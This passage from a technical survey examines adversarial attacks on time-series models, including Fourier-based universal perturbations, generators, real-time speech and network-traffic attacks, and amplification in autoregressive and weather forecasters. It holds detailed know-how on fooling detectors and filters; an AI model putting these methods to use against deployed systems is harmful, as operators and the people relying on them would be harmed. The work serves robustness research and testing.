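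TSA-STAT learns one transformation for each label the model might initially give, and uses it to push all inputs with that label towards a chosen target. On two sets of motion-sensor data, WISDM and HAPT, the targeted attacks succeeded at least 70% of the time in most settings, including against models trained on other adversarial examples. Results were weaker on a dataset of chlorine measurements. Each transformation is trained to give the target class a large margin over the other classes, because attacks with a small margin worked less well on unseen data.

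This attacker needs much more access than one who replays a prepared signal. The attacker must have the model's label for the clean input to choose the transformation, and must control the data before it reaches the model to multiply a reading, because a loudspeaker can only add sound.

TSA-STAT also sets its budget differently, by penalising changes to the mean, standard deviation, root mean square and either skewness or kurtosis (measures of the distribution's shape) instead of capping each change. Its success rates are therefore not comparable with those for a cap of 0.1. None of these statistics depends on the order of the readings, so shuffling a series would incur no penalty. The researchers considered autocorrelation, which does depend on order, but left it out of the final set.

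### When the pattern starts at the wrong moment

An earlier example showed that a universal perturbation applied one step late can push a forecast in a direction the attacker did not intend. The attacker could instead look for a repeating pattern that works on average over all starting points.

For a linear forecaster, this is costly. Over a full cycle of starting points, every weight meets every value of the pattern, so the average shift in the forecast is

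(sum of the weights) × (average of the pattern)

The best pattern is therefore a constant. The six weights used earlier, (0.1, −0.2, 0.05, −0.3, 0.4, 0.6), sum to 0.65, so with a limit of 0.1 the constant moves the forecast by 0.065, compared with 0.165 for a correctly aligned perturbation. If the model subtracts the mean of each window, even the constant has no effect.

Nonlinear models can be more vulnerable than linear ones. A classifier might respond to a strong tone at some frequency no matter when the tone starts, and an attacker can exploit this by adding the tone continuously.

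*Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* trains a perturbation for this purpose. It stores the perturbation as Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and timing of the wave at each frequency. In each training step it shifts the whole pattern by a random amount t, by multiplying the coefficient at frequency k by

e^(i2πkt/T)

where T is the pattern's length. The multiplication changes each wave's timing but not its strength. The attack then converts the pattern back into a series, adds it to a training example and adjusts the coefficients to worsen the classification.

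A second term in the loss penalises any frequency that is more than twice as strong in the altered signal as in the clean one. This keeps the perturbation within the signal's own frequencies, so a filter cannot remove it without also removing the signal. In the last fifth of training, the penalty switches to a logarithmic scale so that it also constrains weak frequencies. The published update rule mistakenly adds the gradient of the combined loss instead of subtracting it.

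The experiments used one-second spoken commands and recordings of the electrical noise from 20 household devices. The table shows success rates on validation data when the attacker had the model's gradients.

| Data | Trained over shifts | Trained without shifts, aligned | Trained without shifts, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 30% to 37% at every shift | 35% | below 15% |
| Household devices | 70% to 73% at every shift | not stated | lower than when aligned |

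On speech, an attack trained over shifts worked almost as well as an aligned one. The success rate was 15% to 20% against a second model with the same design and training data but different weights.

These perturbations had a tenth of the signal's power, so their typical amplitude was about 32% of the signal's. One result suggests that noise this large can cause many errors by itself. When the researchers tested the pattern on a separate speech-to-text system, at an even higher relative strength, it succeeded on 50.5% of inputs, compared with 48.3% for random noise of the same power. Without the logarithmic stage of training, the pattern succeeded on 73.6%, so matching the signal's weak frequencies had removed most of its advantage over noise.

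The frequency constraint helped the attack withstand filtering. On speech, the attack still succeeded at least 32% of the time after low-pass filtering, while FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 40% to below 20% at the lowest cutoffs. The constraint also made the attack harder to detect. One common type of detector transforms the input, for example by compressing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. Four such detectors averaged 0.57 against the Fourier attack on speech and 0.83 against the ordinary universal perturbation, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Failed attacks may explain part of the low score, since they leave the prediction largely unchanged. They cannot explain all of it, because the detectors scored only 0.56 on the household devices, where most attacks succeeded.

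### Training a generator instead

An attacker can train a generator in advance, much as they would compute a universal perturbation, but the generator still makes a new perturbation for each input. *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* (2019) trained such a generator against a copy of the target model and found vulnerable classifiers on all 42 datasets tested. Belkhouja and Doppa object that the method fails on many individual inputs and works for only some target classes.

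*GENADA* is a newer version of the idea. Its generator G reads the whole series and returns

δ = ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function keeps every change within the limit ε. During training, the target classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to make it choose the wrong label out of two. When attacking, *GENADA* replaces tanh with the sign function, so every time step changes by the full ε. The attack needs only one forward pass through the generator and no gradient from the target.

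Across the three datasets and three classifiers described earlier, the single-pass attack *GENADA* changed 71% of predictions on average, compared with 48% for FGSM and 80% for the iterated gradient attack. The comparison favours *GENADA* because each of its figures is the best result from several generator designs. *GENADA* has been tested only on problems with two classes.

Although *GENADA* assumes a black-box attacker, training the generator requires the target's gradients. A second version reduces this need by learning to copy perturbations that an iterated attack already computed. On two of the Strawberry classifiers, the copy did better than the original attack, although the paper calls the original's strength a hard upper limit for the copy. This is possible because an imperfect copy can fool inputs that the original attack missed.

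The generator suits an attacker who must alter many stored series quickly. It needs the whole series as input, so an attacker who must act before a recording is complete cannot use it, but can apply a universal perturbation from the first reading.

### Learning the pattern and subtracting it

An attacker who repeats a perturbation risks a defender learning it. If the defender knows what the clean signal should have been, they can subtract it from the received signal to get the perturbation plus any measurement noise. They can then restore later inputs by subtracting the learned perturbation.

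Without a known clean signal, the defender can estimate the pattern by subtracting the average of earlier clean windows from the average of many altered ones. Averaging tends to cancel ordinary variation but keeps the repeated pattern. With N independent windows and a standard deviation of σ at each step, the typical error is σ/√N, assuming the clean average is accurate and has not drifted. For σ = 1 and a pattern of ±0.1, 100 windows leave an error as large as the pattern. With 900 windows the error is 0.033, small enough to get the sign right at almost every step. If the pattern starts at random moments, the defender must align the windows first, or the average will blur it.

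*Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (2022) states that several defences can detect and erase universal perturbations, but its experiments concern a different attack, which plants a trigger during training. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021) tested such defences on radio signals in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*. Receivers often get pilot signals whose content is known in advance, which a defender can use to estimate a jammer's perturbation.

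A classifier identified which of eleven methods a transmitter used to encode data with 69% accuracy. A single universal perturbation reduced accuracy only to 67% when the defender subtracted an estimate of it.

The researchers then trained a generator that takes a random number z instead of the input and returns a different universal perturbation for each z. Its objective is the average loss over the training signals and the random numbers. An extra term keeps the perturbations far apart, so that learning one reveals little about the next. This attack reduced accuracy to 23% against the subtracting defence. Unlike *GENADA*, it needs no information about the signal it disrupts.

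The researchers also trained the generator to make its perturbations resemble ordinary radio noise. This cut a detector's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.6 (they give 0.5 as the score for guessing) and weakened the attack only slightly.

These results may not carry over to other sensors. A thermometer has no pilot signal, so a defender would need a second thermometer or many altered windows. An attacker may also be able to change patterns without a special generator, since Rathore and colleagues found that shuffling the training data differently produced different universal perturbations for the same dataset. In image research, fine-tuning a model on precomputed universal perturbations gave only marginal protection. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model learning to resist only those patterns. A tester should therefore evaluate a subtracting defence on patterns the defender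 has not had a chance to learn.

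## Acting before the rest of the data arrives

An attacker on a live feed can use the readings that have already arrived to choose changes to later ones, unlike an attacker who replays a universal perturbation. Gong and colleagues impose a causal limit, under which the change at step t may depend only on readings up to step t − d − 1, where d is the delay.

### What waiting costs

Waiting gives this attacker more information but leaves fewer steps to change. Suppose an input has ten steps, the attacker can move the output by 0.1 at each step, and the right direction differs from input to input. The attacker chooses when to start, then pushes in the direction that seems more likely at that point for all the remaining steps. If p is the probability that this direction is right, the expected shift in the right direction is 0.1 × (steps left) × (2p − 1).

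| Steps waited | Chance of the right direction | Steps left | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 70% | 8 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 85% | 6 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 95% | 4 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 99% | 2 | 0.20 |

Waiting four steps is best here for an attacker who can't change direction after starting. An attacker who can change direction does better by starting at once and updating the guess every two steps, for an expected shift of 0.60. If the budget caps each step separately, waiting gains nothing, because the budget for a skipped step can't be used later.

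Waiting helps when the attacker can make only a few changes. It can also help when acting would interfere with what the attacker can observe. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Unspoken*, point out that an attacker who plays noise into a room can no longer record clean speech there, so their attacker listens first and acts afterwards.

### Imitating an attack that uses the whole recording

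Gong and colleagues attacked a voice-command network that recognises ten words with 88.7% accuracy. The attacker can query the network for confidence scores and only has to decide when to emit each of the five 0.01-second bursts.

Learning this by trial and error is hard, because the attacker can't tell whether the bursts worked until after the last one, and the recogniser's confidence in half a word is a poor guide to the outcome. The researchers therefore started with an "expert" that is free of the causal limit and searches the whole recording for the five best times, using differential evolution, the method behind nVITA. With a population of 10 and 75 iterations, the search takes about 750 queries per recording, or about 15 million for the more than 20,000 recordings they needed.

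They then trained a recurrent network to predict the expert's five times from only the beginning of a recording. Each recording supplies 16,000 training examples, one for each point where it could be cut off, all with the same five times as the answer. During an attack, the network revises its predictions every 0.01 seconds and emits a burst as soon as a predicted time has arrived or passed. In one plotted example, the network emitted three of the five bursts before its predictions settled.

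The real-time attack changed the label of up to 43.5% of recordings, compared with 90.5% for the expert. On recordings the recogniser had not seen in training, the maximum was 42.2%. These figures are for bursts as loud as the recording format allows, added digitally rather than played in a room.

The bursts missed the expert's times by an average of 0.1135 seconds. Even with the complete recording, the network's predictions were off by 0.1091 seconds. Gong and colleagues conclude that most of the error comes from poor prediction and little from having to act early. Each error is about eleven times the length of a burst, and the two differ by less than half a burst.

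This split does not measure the effect of the missing data, though. A network that predicts badly even from the whole recording would lose little accuracy by acting early, and a better one might lose more. Part of the prediction error also comes from the expert, whose random search can return different times on different runs. Training on squared error makes this worse. If the expert picked 0.2 seconds in half its runs and 0.8 in the other half, the network would learn to predict 0.5, a time the expert never picked.

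The real-time attack clearly beat random noise. Comparing it with five bursts at the same fixed times in every recording would be a harder test and would show how much listening contributes to the attack.

### Predicting what comes next

An attacker can also predict the coming data and compute the attack against the prediction. *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models* (Joe, Shin and Hamm, 2022) does this for networks that return an output at every step. The attacker has the model's gradients and can read each input before altering it. Future data matters because changing the current input also alters the network's internal state, which affects later outputs.

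They compared four attackers. The greedy one considers only the current output, and the clairvoyant one knows all future inputs. The predictive one uses a second network to predict the next few inputs, and the fourth uses readings drawn at random from past data in place of future inputs.

On average, the predictive attacker produced the target labels 98% as often as the clairvoyant one and 1.38 times as often as the greedy one. The attacker with random readings performed 93% as well as the predictive one. Most of the gain over the greedy attack therefore came from accounting for the internal state at all, and fairly little from predicting the inputs well.

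Inaccurate predictions can make a predictive attack less successful than a greedy one. Looking further ahead helped only as far as the predictor was reliable. Joe and colleagues also mixed 40% noise into the predictions. Against a model that predicts deaths in hospital, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 80%, well above the greedy attack's 52%. Against a model that identifies people by their walk, it fell from 34% to 25%, below the greedy attack's 28%. They write that the noisy version still beats the greedy attack, which is true of their other datasets but not of the walking data.

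They also rebuilt the imitation attack and tested both methods on changing only the final label. The predictive attack reached 88% to 100% of the expert's performance, and the imitation attack reached 24% to 94%. But the imitation attack needs only one pass through a network, while the predictive attack runs a new optimisation at every step.

Speech is harder to predict than most sensor data. In *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage*, Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick (2021) train a network to predict the perturbation directly, without first predicting the speech. The network takes the last two seconds of speech and returns half a second of noise to play half a second later. Since many different words could follow, training favours noise that disrupts most of them. The table shows the word error rate of DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system. The rate can exceed 100% because the system may insert extra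 words.

| Attack | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 11.3% |
| Random noise | 12.8% |
| PGD on past speech, applied to later speech | 20.5% |
| Predicted perturbation | 80.2% |
| PGD on the whole recording | 100.9% |

The third row shows how quickly a gradient becomes outdated. A perturbation that would have ruined the transcript of the speech it was computed for has little effect on the transcript of the speech that follows.

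Xie and colleagues add a language model. Their system transcribes the speech so far, uses Llama 3 8B to predict the next words, and feeds the text and the sound to a network that generates three seconds of noise. After one second of listening, the system raised the word error rate of another speech recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, from 2% to 35.6%. Without the text, the same network raised it to 15.2%.

Those figures apply only if the noise is ready immediately, but computing it took 0.56 to 0.73 seconds. Averages over the four listening times tested, from one to four seconds, show the effect of this delay.

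| Delay | Sound and text | Sound only | Universal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 13.9% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 12.2% |

Only the one-second delay leaves enough time for the computation. There the text adds 2.8 percentage points, compared with 12.3 at no delay.

It is also unclear whether the advantage comes from predicting the right words. When the researchers replaced the predicted words with what the recogniser would transcribe, the average at no delay fell to 17.9%. Better information should not make an attack weaker, and the researchers trained with a single random seed, so differences between training runs may explain some of the advantage.

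### Forecasting a mobile network's traffic

An attacker targeting a live forecaster has to guess the next reading to know whether to raise or lower the forecast. Miermont and colleagues studied how much a good guess helps the attacker.

The target model takes six traffic measurements from a mobile network cell and predicts how much capacity the operator should reserve for the next interval. Its loss function penalizes any shortage heavily and excess capacity in proportion to its size. The attacker can raise a measurement by sending data from devices they control, or lower it by disconnecting devices that normally transmit constantly.

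At each step, the attacker forecasts the next traffic value and queries the target three times, with the newest measurement unchanged, raised by ε and lowered by ε. The attacker then applies whichever option would cost the operator most if the traffic forecast were correct.

On data from 25 cells in central Milan, with ε at 10% of peak traffic, an attacker with a good traffic forecast raised the average loss from 0.13 to 0.31, a factor of 2.4. An attacker who knew the true next value raised it by a factor of 3.1. The attack did less damage when the forecast had four times the squared error, and less still when the direction was chosen at random. Doubling ε increased the loss more than improving the forecast did.

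On a second dataset, the good forecast raised the average loss only from 0.13 to 0.23. The target's forecasts moved by similar amounts on both datasets, but in Milan more of them started just above actual demand, where a small decrease causes a shortage. Shortages rose from 2.9% to 10.5% of forecasts in Milan and from 2.3% to 4.4% in the second dataset.

Miermont and colleagues simulated the attacker's forecasts by adding random noise to the true next value, which gives the attacker information that a real forecast would lack. In the temperature example, the simple forecaster predicts 16.9 and the next reading is 20. An attacker with a similar forecaster might predict 17 and could not tell that 16.9 is far too low, but an attacker who receives 20 plus or minus a degree could tell almost every time.

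A real attacker would tend to miss the same surges as the target, so the 2.4 figure is probably too high. The researchers call their simulated forecasts an upper bound for a given accuracy. The attacker would still know something useful, because a capacity forecaster deliberately aims above expected demand.

### When the computation takes too long

The delay d counts time steps, so the same computer can be fast enough for one series and too slow for another. Five milliseconds is a negligible fraction of a step on an hourly electricity meter, one step on a motion sensor with 200 readings per second, and 80 steps on audio with 16,000 samples per second. The predictive attack of Joe and colleagues took 0.03 seconds per step on hourly hospital data, which was easily fast enough. On a driving camera it was too slow, taking 0.25 seconds per frame when a new frame arrived every 0.03 seconds.

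*ROOM* (Guesmi, Khasawneh and colleagues, 2022) limits the attacker's computing time as well as the size of the perturbation. A universal attack does all its computation before the input arrives and PGD does all of it afterwards, but *ROOM* splits it between the two. Beforehand, the attacker computes perturbations that push different examples of one class towards the same wrong class, and keeps the perturbation most correlated with the rest. When a new input arrives, PGD starts from that perturbation instead of from zero.

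With ten iterations on images of handwritten digits, starting from the prepared pattern cut a classifier's accuracy to 13.7%, compared with 47.0% from a random start and 84.9% from zero. With 40 iterations, all three starts left accuracy below 2%, so the prepared pattern helps only when the attack has time for few iterations. On small colour photographs, the attack succeeded 60% of the time at 200 images per second, while ordinary PGD processed only 1.4 images per second at the same success rate.

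Guesmi and colleagues tested only images, and their attacker has the complete image before starting. The method saves computing time but doesn't help when data has yet to arrive. Newer fast attacks have the same limitation. *Exploiting Neural Audio Codec Latents for Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2026) reports generating a perturbation in under 7 milliseconds, with targeted success rates of 77% to 99%. But an attack that needs a complete one-second recording can't alter that second of sound as it happens, even if computing the perturbation takes only 7 milliseconds.

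### Choosing which inputs to attack

An attacker who wants to avoid notice may attack only k of the n inputs in a stream, and must decide whether to attack each one before seeing the next. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as a version of the secretary problem, in which an employer interviews candidates one at a time and must hire or reject each on the spot.

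Their method, VIRTUAL+, first watches a fixed number of inputs without attacking and lists the k highest values, where an input's value is the loss an attack on it would cause. From then on it attacks any input that beats the lowest value on the list, and adds that input to the list in its place. Say k is 2, the method watches three inputs, and the values arrive in this order:

5, 3, 8, 4, 6, 7, 9

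After three inputs, the list is 8 and 5. The 4 is too low, so the method skips it. The 6 beats the 5, so the method attacks it and the list becomes 8 and 6. The 7 beats the 6, so the method attacks it too, which uses up the budget just before the 9 arrives. The attacked inputs, 6 and 7, total 13, while the best possible pair, 8 and 9, totals 17.

The researchers tested this on images, estimating the values with a substitute model. With 100 attacks on a set of small photographs, FGSM fooled the target 59.2% of the time when the attacker chose images at random, 86.3% when the attacker used VIRTUAL+, and 87.3% when the attacker chose with full knowledge of the target's losses. The results for PGD on handwritten digits look wrong, because choosing with full knowledge did worse than choosing at random (49.8% against 67.2%), which should not happen if the choice used the true loss.

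Mladenovic and colleagues prove that for k = 2 the method's expected total is at least 42.7% of the best possible total in a long stream, but the proof assumes that inputs arrive in random order, which a time series rarely does. If attacks on electricity forecasts do most damage during the evening peak, an attacker who starts watching at midnight will set a low threshold overnight and use up the whole budget by morning. The attacker would do better to compare each hour with the same hour on earlier days. The method also needs the correct label of each image to compute the values, and for a forecaster the correct answer has not arrived yet.

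### Attacking where the forecaster is uncertain

*INTARG*, a 2026 attack on minute-by-minute forecasts of household electricity use, chooses its moments by the width of a prediction interval. The attacker has the model's gradients but only a limited stretch of recent data, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a forecaster on three quarters of the initial data, together with models of a low and a high quantile of the next value.
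2. Use the remaining quarter to check how often the true value falls outside the two quantiles, and widen the interval until it covers the intended share.
3. At each new minute, compare the width of the current interval with recent widths. If it is among the widest 10%, attack the forecaster's input with FGSM, BIM or NI-FGSM, another momentum method.

A wide interval normally means lower confidence, but the researchers state that larger widths mean higher confidence and describe this rule as attacking when the forecaster is most confident. They also write that the intervals widen in volatile periods and narrow in stable ones, which implies that the rule picks the moments when the forecaster is least sure.

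That matters for the main result, an error up to 2.42 times that of an attack that ignores the intervals. The researchers measured the error only at the attacked steps and did not report the clean error there. Suppose the clean error is 0.20 at uncertain moments and 0.05 at others, and an attack adds 0.05 everywhere. The error under attack is then 0.25 at uncertain moments and 0.10 at others, a ratio of 2.5, although the attack did equal damage at both.

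The published figures allow a rough estimate of the missing clean error. The table shows the error on data from 25 houses in Texas. The last column gives the estimate, found by extending a straight line through the results for the smallest and largest ε back to ε = 0, where there is no attack.

| Attack | Chosen by | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 | ε = 0.15 | Extended to ε = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Wide interval | 0.230 | 0.245 | 0.257 | 0.217 |
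| BIM | Wide interval | 0.241 | 0.268 | 0.289 | 0.217 |
| NI-FGSM | Wide interval | 0.242 | 0.269 | 0.290 | 0.218 |
| FGSM | No selection | 0.098 | 0.130 | 0.161 | 0.067 |
| BIM | No selection | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.062 |
| NI-FGSM | No selection | 0.104 | 0.141 | 0.179 | 0.067 |

The lines for the three selective attacks have different slopes but meet at almost the same point, as they would if 0.217 were the clean error at the selected steps. If so, the selective attacks added at most 0.07 to the error, the unselective ones added up to 0.12, and the interval rule mostly found moments when the forecast was already bad. This is only an estimate, since the damage may not grow linearly, and the lines for the paper's other dataset meet less closely.

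Many of the attacks fell at peaks in demand, when an error may cost the operator more, so these could still be sensible times to attack. To test whether the rule helps, a tester should run the same attack at the widest 10% of intervals, the narrowest 10% and a random 10%, and report the error at those steps before and after the attack.

The selective attacks in *INTARG* also looked harder to detect. The detector compared each input's internal features with those of its neighbours. On the single-household dataset, its F1 score was 0.02 to 0.25 for the selective attacks and 0.27 to 0.60 for the unselective ones. On the Texas data the ranges overlapped, at 0.20 to 0.27 and 0.24 to 0.42. F1 tends to fall when attacks are rare, even if each one is just as visible. *INTARG* describes the unselective baseline as attacking every step but also reports matching the attack rates, so it is unclear how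 rare the baseline's attacks were.

### Checking for hidden use of future data

An attack can look causal but still use data that a live attacker would not have. The earlier test, which replaces later data and reruns the attack, detects this only if the tester replaces the data everywhere the attack's code can read it, including in the forecast targets and any scaling constants. The tester should also try several cut-off points, including one just before a sudden jump in the data.

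When the tester replaces everything after step s, the attacker's access determines which changes must match. If the attacker reads each value before altering it, all changes up to step s must match. Under the stricter limit of Gong and colleagues, all changes up to step s + d + 1 must match, because the change at that step may use only data up to step s.

The most common leak is a loss that contains the true future values. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) defines the attacker's goal as the squared distance between the forecast and the values that actually followed. This suits the paper's purpose of training a forecaster against the worst case, but it can't be computed on a live feed. A live attacker can instead use the model's clean forecast, a chosen target or a separate forecast. The simulated forecasts of Miermont and colleagues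 would also fail the check, because replacing the next value changes the "forecast" of it. *INTARG* does not specify what its gradient attacks use in place of the true next value.

Normalising the whole series at once is a less obvious way of using future data. When the temperature record 12, 14, 13, 17, 16, 15, 18, 20 is scaled to run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 allows changes of up to 0.8 degrees. After only the first four readings, the range is 5 degrees instead of 8, and the same limit allows 0.5. The final reading of 20 therefore lets the attacker change the early readings by more. *INTARG* avoids this by taking its scaling limits from the initial data.

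The attack by Xie and colleagues has a leak of this kind, which they disclose. The shape of their noise depends only on past speech, but they set its volume from the exact energy of the speech it will cover, which the attacker has not heard yet. They measured that estimating this energy from past speech would typically change the volume by about 16%, so the leak is probably minor.

The third source is gradients from later windows. The consistent perturbations of Su and colleagues use these gradients, so they fail the check. A live version would have to fill those windows with predicted readings.

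An attack that fails the data-replacement test can still serve as an upper limit if the tester labels it as one. If an attack passes, the tester should also confirm that the training data for the attacker's own predictor ends before the attack begins, since the predictor may have learned from the test period. The tester should time each change on realistic hardware as well, because replacing data cannot reveal an attack that is too slow to run.

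## Errors that spread through a forecaster's own predictions

An autoregressive forecaster feeds its predictions back as inputs, so an attacker who changes a single reading alters the first forecast directly and later forecasts through the earlier ones. Kurniawan and colleagues write that early perturbations spread through the forecast "with amplifying effects", but this amplification occurs only in some models.

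### From one changed reading to every later forecast

The simplest autoregressive forecaster multiplies the latest value, x, by a fixed number a:

ŷ₁ = a · x, ŷ₂ = a · ŷ₁ = a² · x, …, ŷₕ = aʰ · x

If an attacker adds d to x, the first forecast changes by a · d. The second forecast multiplies that change by a again, and after h steps the change is aʰ · d. A constant term in the model would not affect these changes, because it appears in both the clean and the altered forecast and cancels.

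After ten steps, the change is 0.35d if a is 0.9 and 1.63d if a is 1.05, so only the second model amplifies the perturbation. If that model has no constant term, its forecast grows at the same rate as the error, so the percentage error stays the same. For example, it predicts 32.6 after ten steps from a reading of 20. If the reading is 21, which is 5% higher, it predicts 34.2, which is also 5% higher.

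With several lags, the error can rise and fall. The table shows how far each forecast moves when the latest reading rises by 1.

| Forecaster | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 × latest | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 1.05 × latest | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 × last three | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 × latest − 0.6 × the one before | 1.50 | 1.65 | 1.11 | 0.11 |

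The third row is the temperature forecaster from earlier, whose error grew over the first three forecasts. That error soon levels off at two thirds of the original change. In the fourth row, the error first exceeds the original change and then almost disappears, so a tester who stopped after two steps would wrongly conclude that it keeps growing.

The long-run behaviour of errors depends on the matrix that turns the last few values into the next few. Errors eventually fade if its spectral radius, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1, and generally grow if it is above 1. The spectral radii for the four models are 0.9, 1.05, 1 and 0.77. In a neural network, the response to a small change varies from step to step, so the attacker multiplies the slopes from each step. Slopes of 1.5, 1.2 and 0.5 multiply to 0.9, so the change grows in the first two steps but is slightly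 smaller than its original size after the third.

"Early" can also refer to a change near the start of the input window. A one-lag model ignores such a change because it reads only the latest value, but a model with an internal state can carry it forward. Anand and Pappas analyse both effects in a linear version of SpaceTime, a forecaster with such a state. Their bound on the damage grows exponentially with the window's length if the part that processes the input is unstable, and with the forecast horizon if the part that feeds back predictions is unstable.

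Their experiment is weak evidence for the second effect. They trained linear predictors on a noisy sine wave and found that the error under attack rose with the horizon. But the spectral radius of the feedback part was between 0.998 and 1.003, so a change would grow by at most about 3% in ten steps. If they measured the error by Euclidean length, as in their bound, it may have risen only because a longer forecast has more values to add up. In the model with a = 0.9, the Euclidean length of the error is 0.90d over one step and 1.94d over ten, even though the error at the tenth step is only 0.35d.

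### The gradient of a random forecast

Dang-Nhu and colleagues attacked forecasters that predict a probability distribution. At each step, a recurrent network updates its internal state hᵢ, computes a mean and a standard deviation from it, and draws the next value at random:

hᵢ = network(hᵢ₋₁, yᵢ₋₁)

yᵢ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ(hᵢ) and standard deviation σ(hᵢ)

The network then takes the drawn value as input for the next step. Repeating the process gives many possible futures, and the forecast is the average over them of some statistic χ, such as the price in ten days. This average usually has no exact formula, because each draw changes the distributions that follow.

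The attacker minimises

‖δ‖ + c · (distance between the average of χ and the target)

for several values of c, and keeps the best result within the budget. This requires the gradient of an average over random samples. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compare two ways to estimate it from L sampled futures.

The score-function estimator is

average of χ(yˡ) · ∇ log q(yˡ | x + δ)

where yˡ is one sampled future and q is the probability density that the model assigns to it. It measures how the perturbation changes the likelihood of each future, and gives more weight to futures with a large χ. It doesn't use the slope of χ.

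The reparametrisation estimator draws the random numbers first. If each ηᵢ comes from a standard normal distribution, the attacker can write

yᵢ = μ(hᵢ) + σ(hᵢ) · ηᵢ

When the ηᵢ are held fixed, each sampled future is a deterministic function of the perturbation. The attacker can so differentiate χ along each sampled future, including through the sampled values fed back into the forecaster, and average the gradients.

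The one-lag model shows why this is less noisy. Suppose y = a(x + δ) + ση and the attacker wants the gradient of the average of y, which is a. Reparametrisation gives exactly a for every sample. The score function gives y · aη/σ, which also averages a but has a standard deviation of

a · √(2 + m²/σ²)

where m is the mean forecast. For a = 0.9, m = 16 and σ = 1, that is 14.5. Averaging 50 samples, the number used in the stock attacks, leaves a typical error of 2.0, more than twice the gradient itself. The estimate would have the wrong sign about a third of the time, and reducing the error to a tenth of the gradient would take about 26,000 samples.

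A standard remedy is to subtract m from y before multiplying, which cuts the standard deviation to 1.3. The published estimator doesn't include this, so the comparison may understate the score function's performance. The score function also works when χ is a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a price reaches a certain level. Reparametrisation doesn't, because the slope of χ is then zero for almost every sample.

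If σ is constant, adding randomness to the one-lag model still moves the average forecast by aʰ · d, but the spread of possible futures also grows. With σ = 1, the standard deviation after ten steps is 2.15 for a = 0.9 and 4.02 for a = 1.05. Relative to this spread, the effect of the perturbation falls between the first step and the tenth from 0.90d to 0.16d in the first model and from 1.05d to 0.41d in the second. An error can therefore grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the forecast's uncertainty.

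### Stock trading and electricity use

In the stock experiments, the network read 241 daily prices of a company in the S&P 500 and predicted the next ten. The researchers first used the forecasts to label each stock "buy", "sell" or "uncertain", depending on whether the 95% confidence interval for the predicted average return was above, below or across a threshold. This interval reflects only sampling error, and with 10,000 samples it was about one percentage point wide. A shift of slightly more than one point in the expected ten-day return could therefore change some "buy" labels to "sell".

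The budget ε limits the Euclidean length of the relative price changes. At ε = 0.1, which allows a change of 0.64% to every price, the reparametrisation attack succeeded in 16% more cases than the score-function attack. When the researchers conditioned the forecasts on an assumed price for the tenth day, the reparametrisation attack succeeded about 80% of the time at the same ε, which they describe as very similar to the result without the condition.

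They then attacked a strategy that buys the ten stocks with the highest predicted returns and sells the ten with the lowest. Without an attack, the strategy gained 0.96% over ten days on average. A perturbation budget of ε = 0.016, or about 0.1% per price if spread evenly, was enough to turn the gain into a loss.

The attack perturbs every stock's price history. It uses the later returns, which a real trader would not know, to push each forecast to the opposite side of the threshold from the true return. It can therefore do more damage than reversing the model's ranking, which would turn the 0.96% gain into an equal loss. The test also leaves later prices unchanged, but a trader who moved a stock's price today would probably affect tomorrow's price too.

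The attack targeted only the hour 18 forecast among the 24 hourly electricity forecasts, trying to raise or lower it by half. At ε = 0.8, the median forecast was about 20% too low when the attacker tried to lower it and 15% too high when the attacker tried to raise it. At ε = 1.0, 70% of the forecasts were at least 20% too low. If the budget is relative, as it is for stocks, ε = 1.0 allows a change of 7.7% to each of the 168 input values, a much larger perturbation than the one that made the trading strategy lose money.

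In the plotted examples, the altered forecast follows the clean one for the first few hours and then drops well below it. This pattern is consistent with amplification, but an attack on hour 18 should also produce it, because the attacker gains nothing by changing the forecasts for the first few hours. A forecaster without feedback could show the same pattern. If it repeats the value from 24 hours earlier, an attacker could lower the reading it will copy for hour 18 without changing the forecast for any other hour. Kurniawan and colleagues cite this paper for their claim about amplification, but the electricity experiment doesn't establish that claim.

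### An attack on weather forecasts

Real amplification is more likely in weather forecasting, because small differences in the atmosphere tend to grow. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's global weather model. GenCast uses the two latest states of the atmosphere to predict the next one, 12 hours ahead, then feeds that prediction back in as input for the next step.

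GenCast starts each prediction from random noise and refines it in 40 rounds. Differentiating through all 40 would take too much computation, so the attack uses two rounds per prediction and draws new noise in each of its 50 iterations. As in reparametrisation, the gradient passes through the sampled values. With a cruder, single-round approximation, the attack achieved 59% of its original effect on wind, 72% on temperature and 34% on rain.

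The researchers targeted forecasts two days ahead, which take four predictions. By increasing the noise in the weather data by 0.25%, they could raise the forecast at a chosen place by an average of 30.7 metres per second for wind, 24.6°C for temperature or 221 mm for rainfall over 12 hours.

Feedback may not explain all of this effect. The attack can change every value in both states, each of which contains more than five million. As with the linear forecaster, many tiny changes in the right directions can add up to a large shift in a single prediction. The main tests used only one lead time, so they can't distinguish this shift from growth over the four predictions. Measuring the same perturbation's effect after each prediction would separate the two.

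### Predicting step by step or all at once

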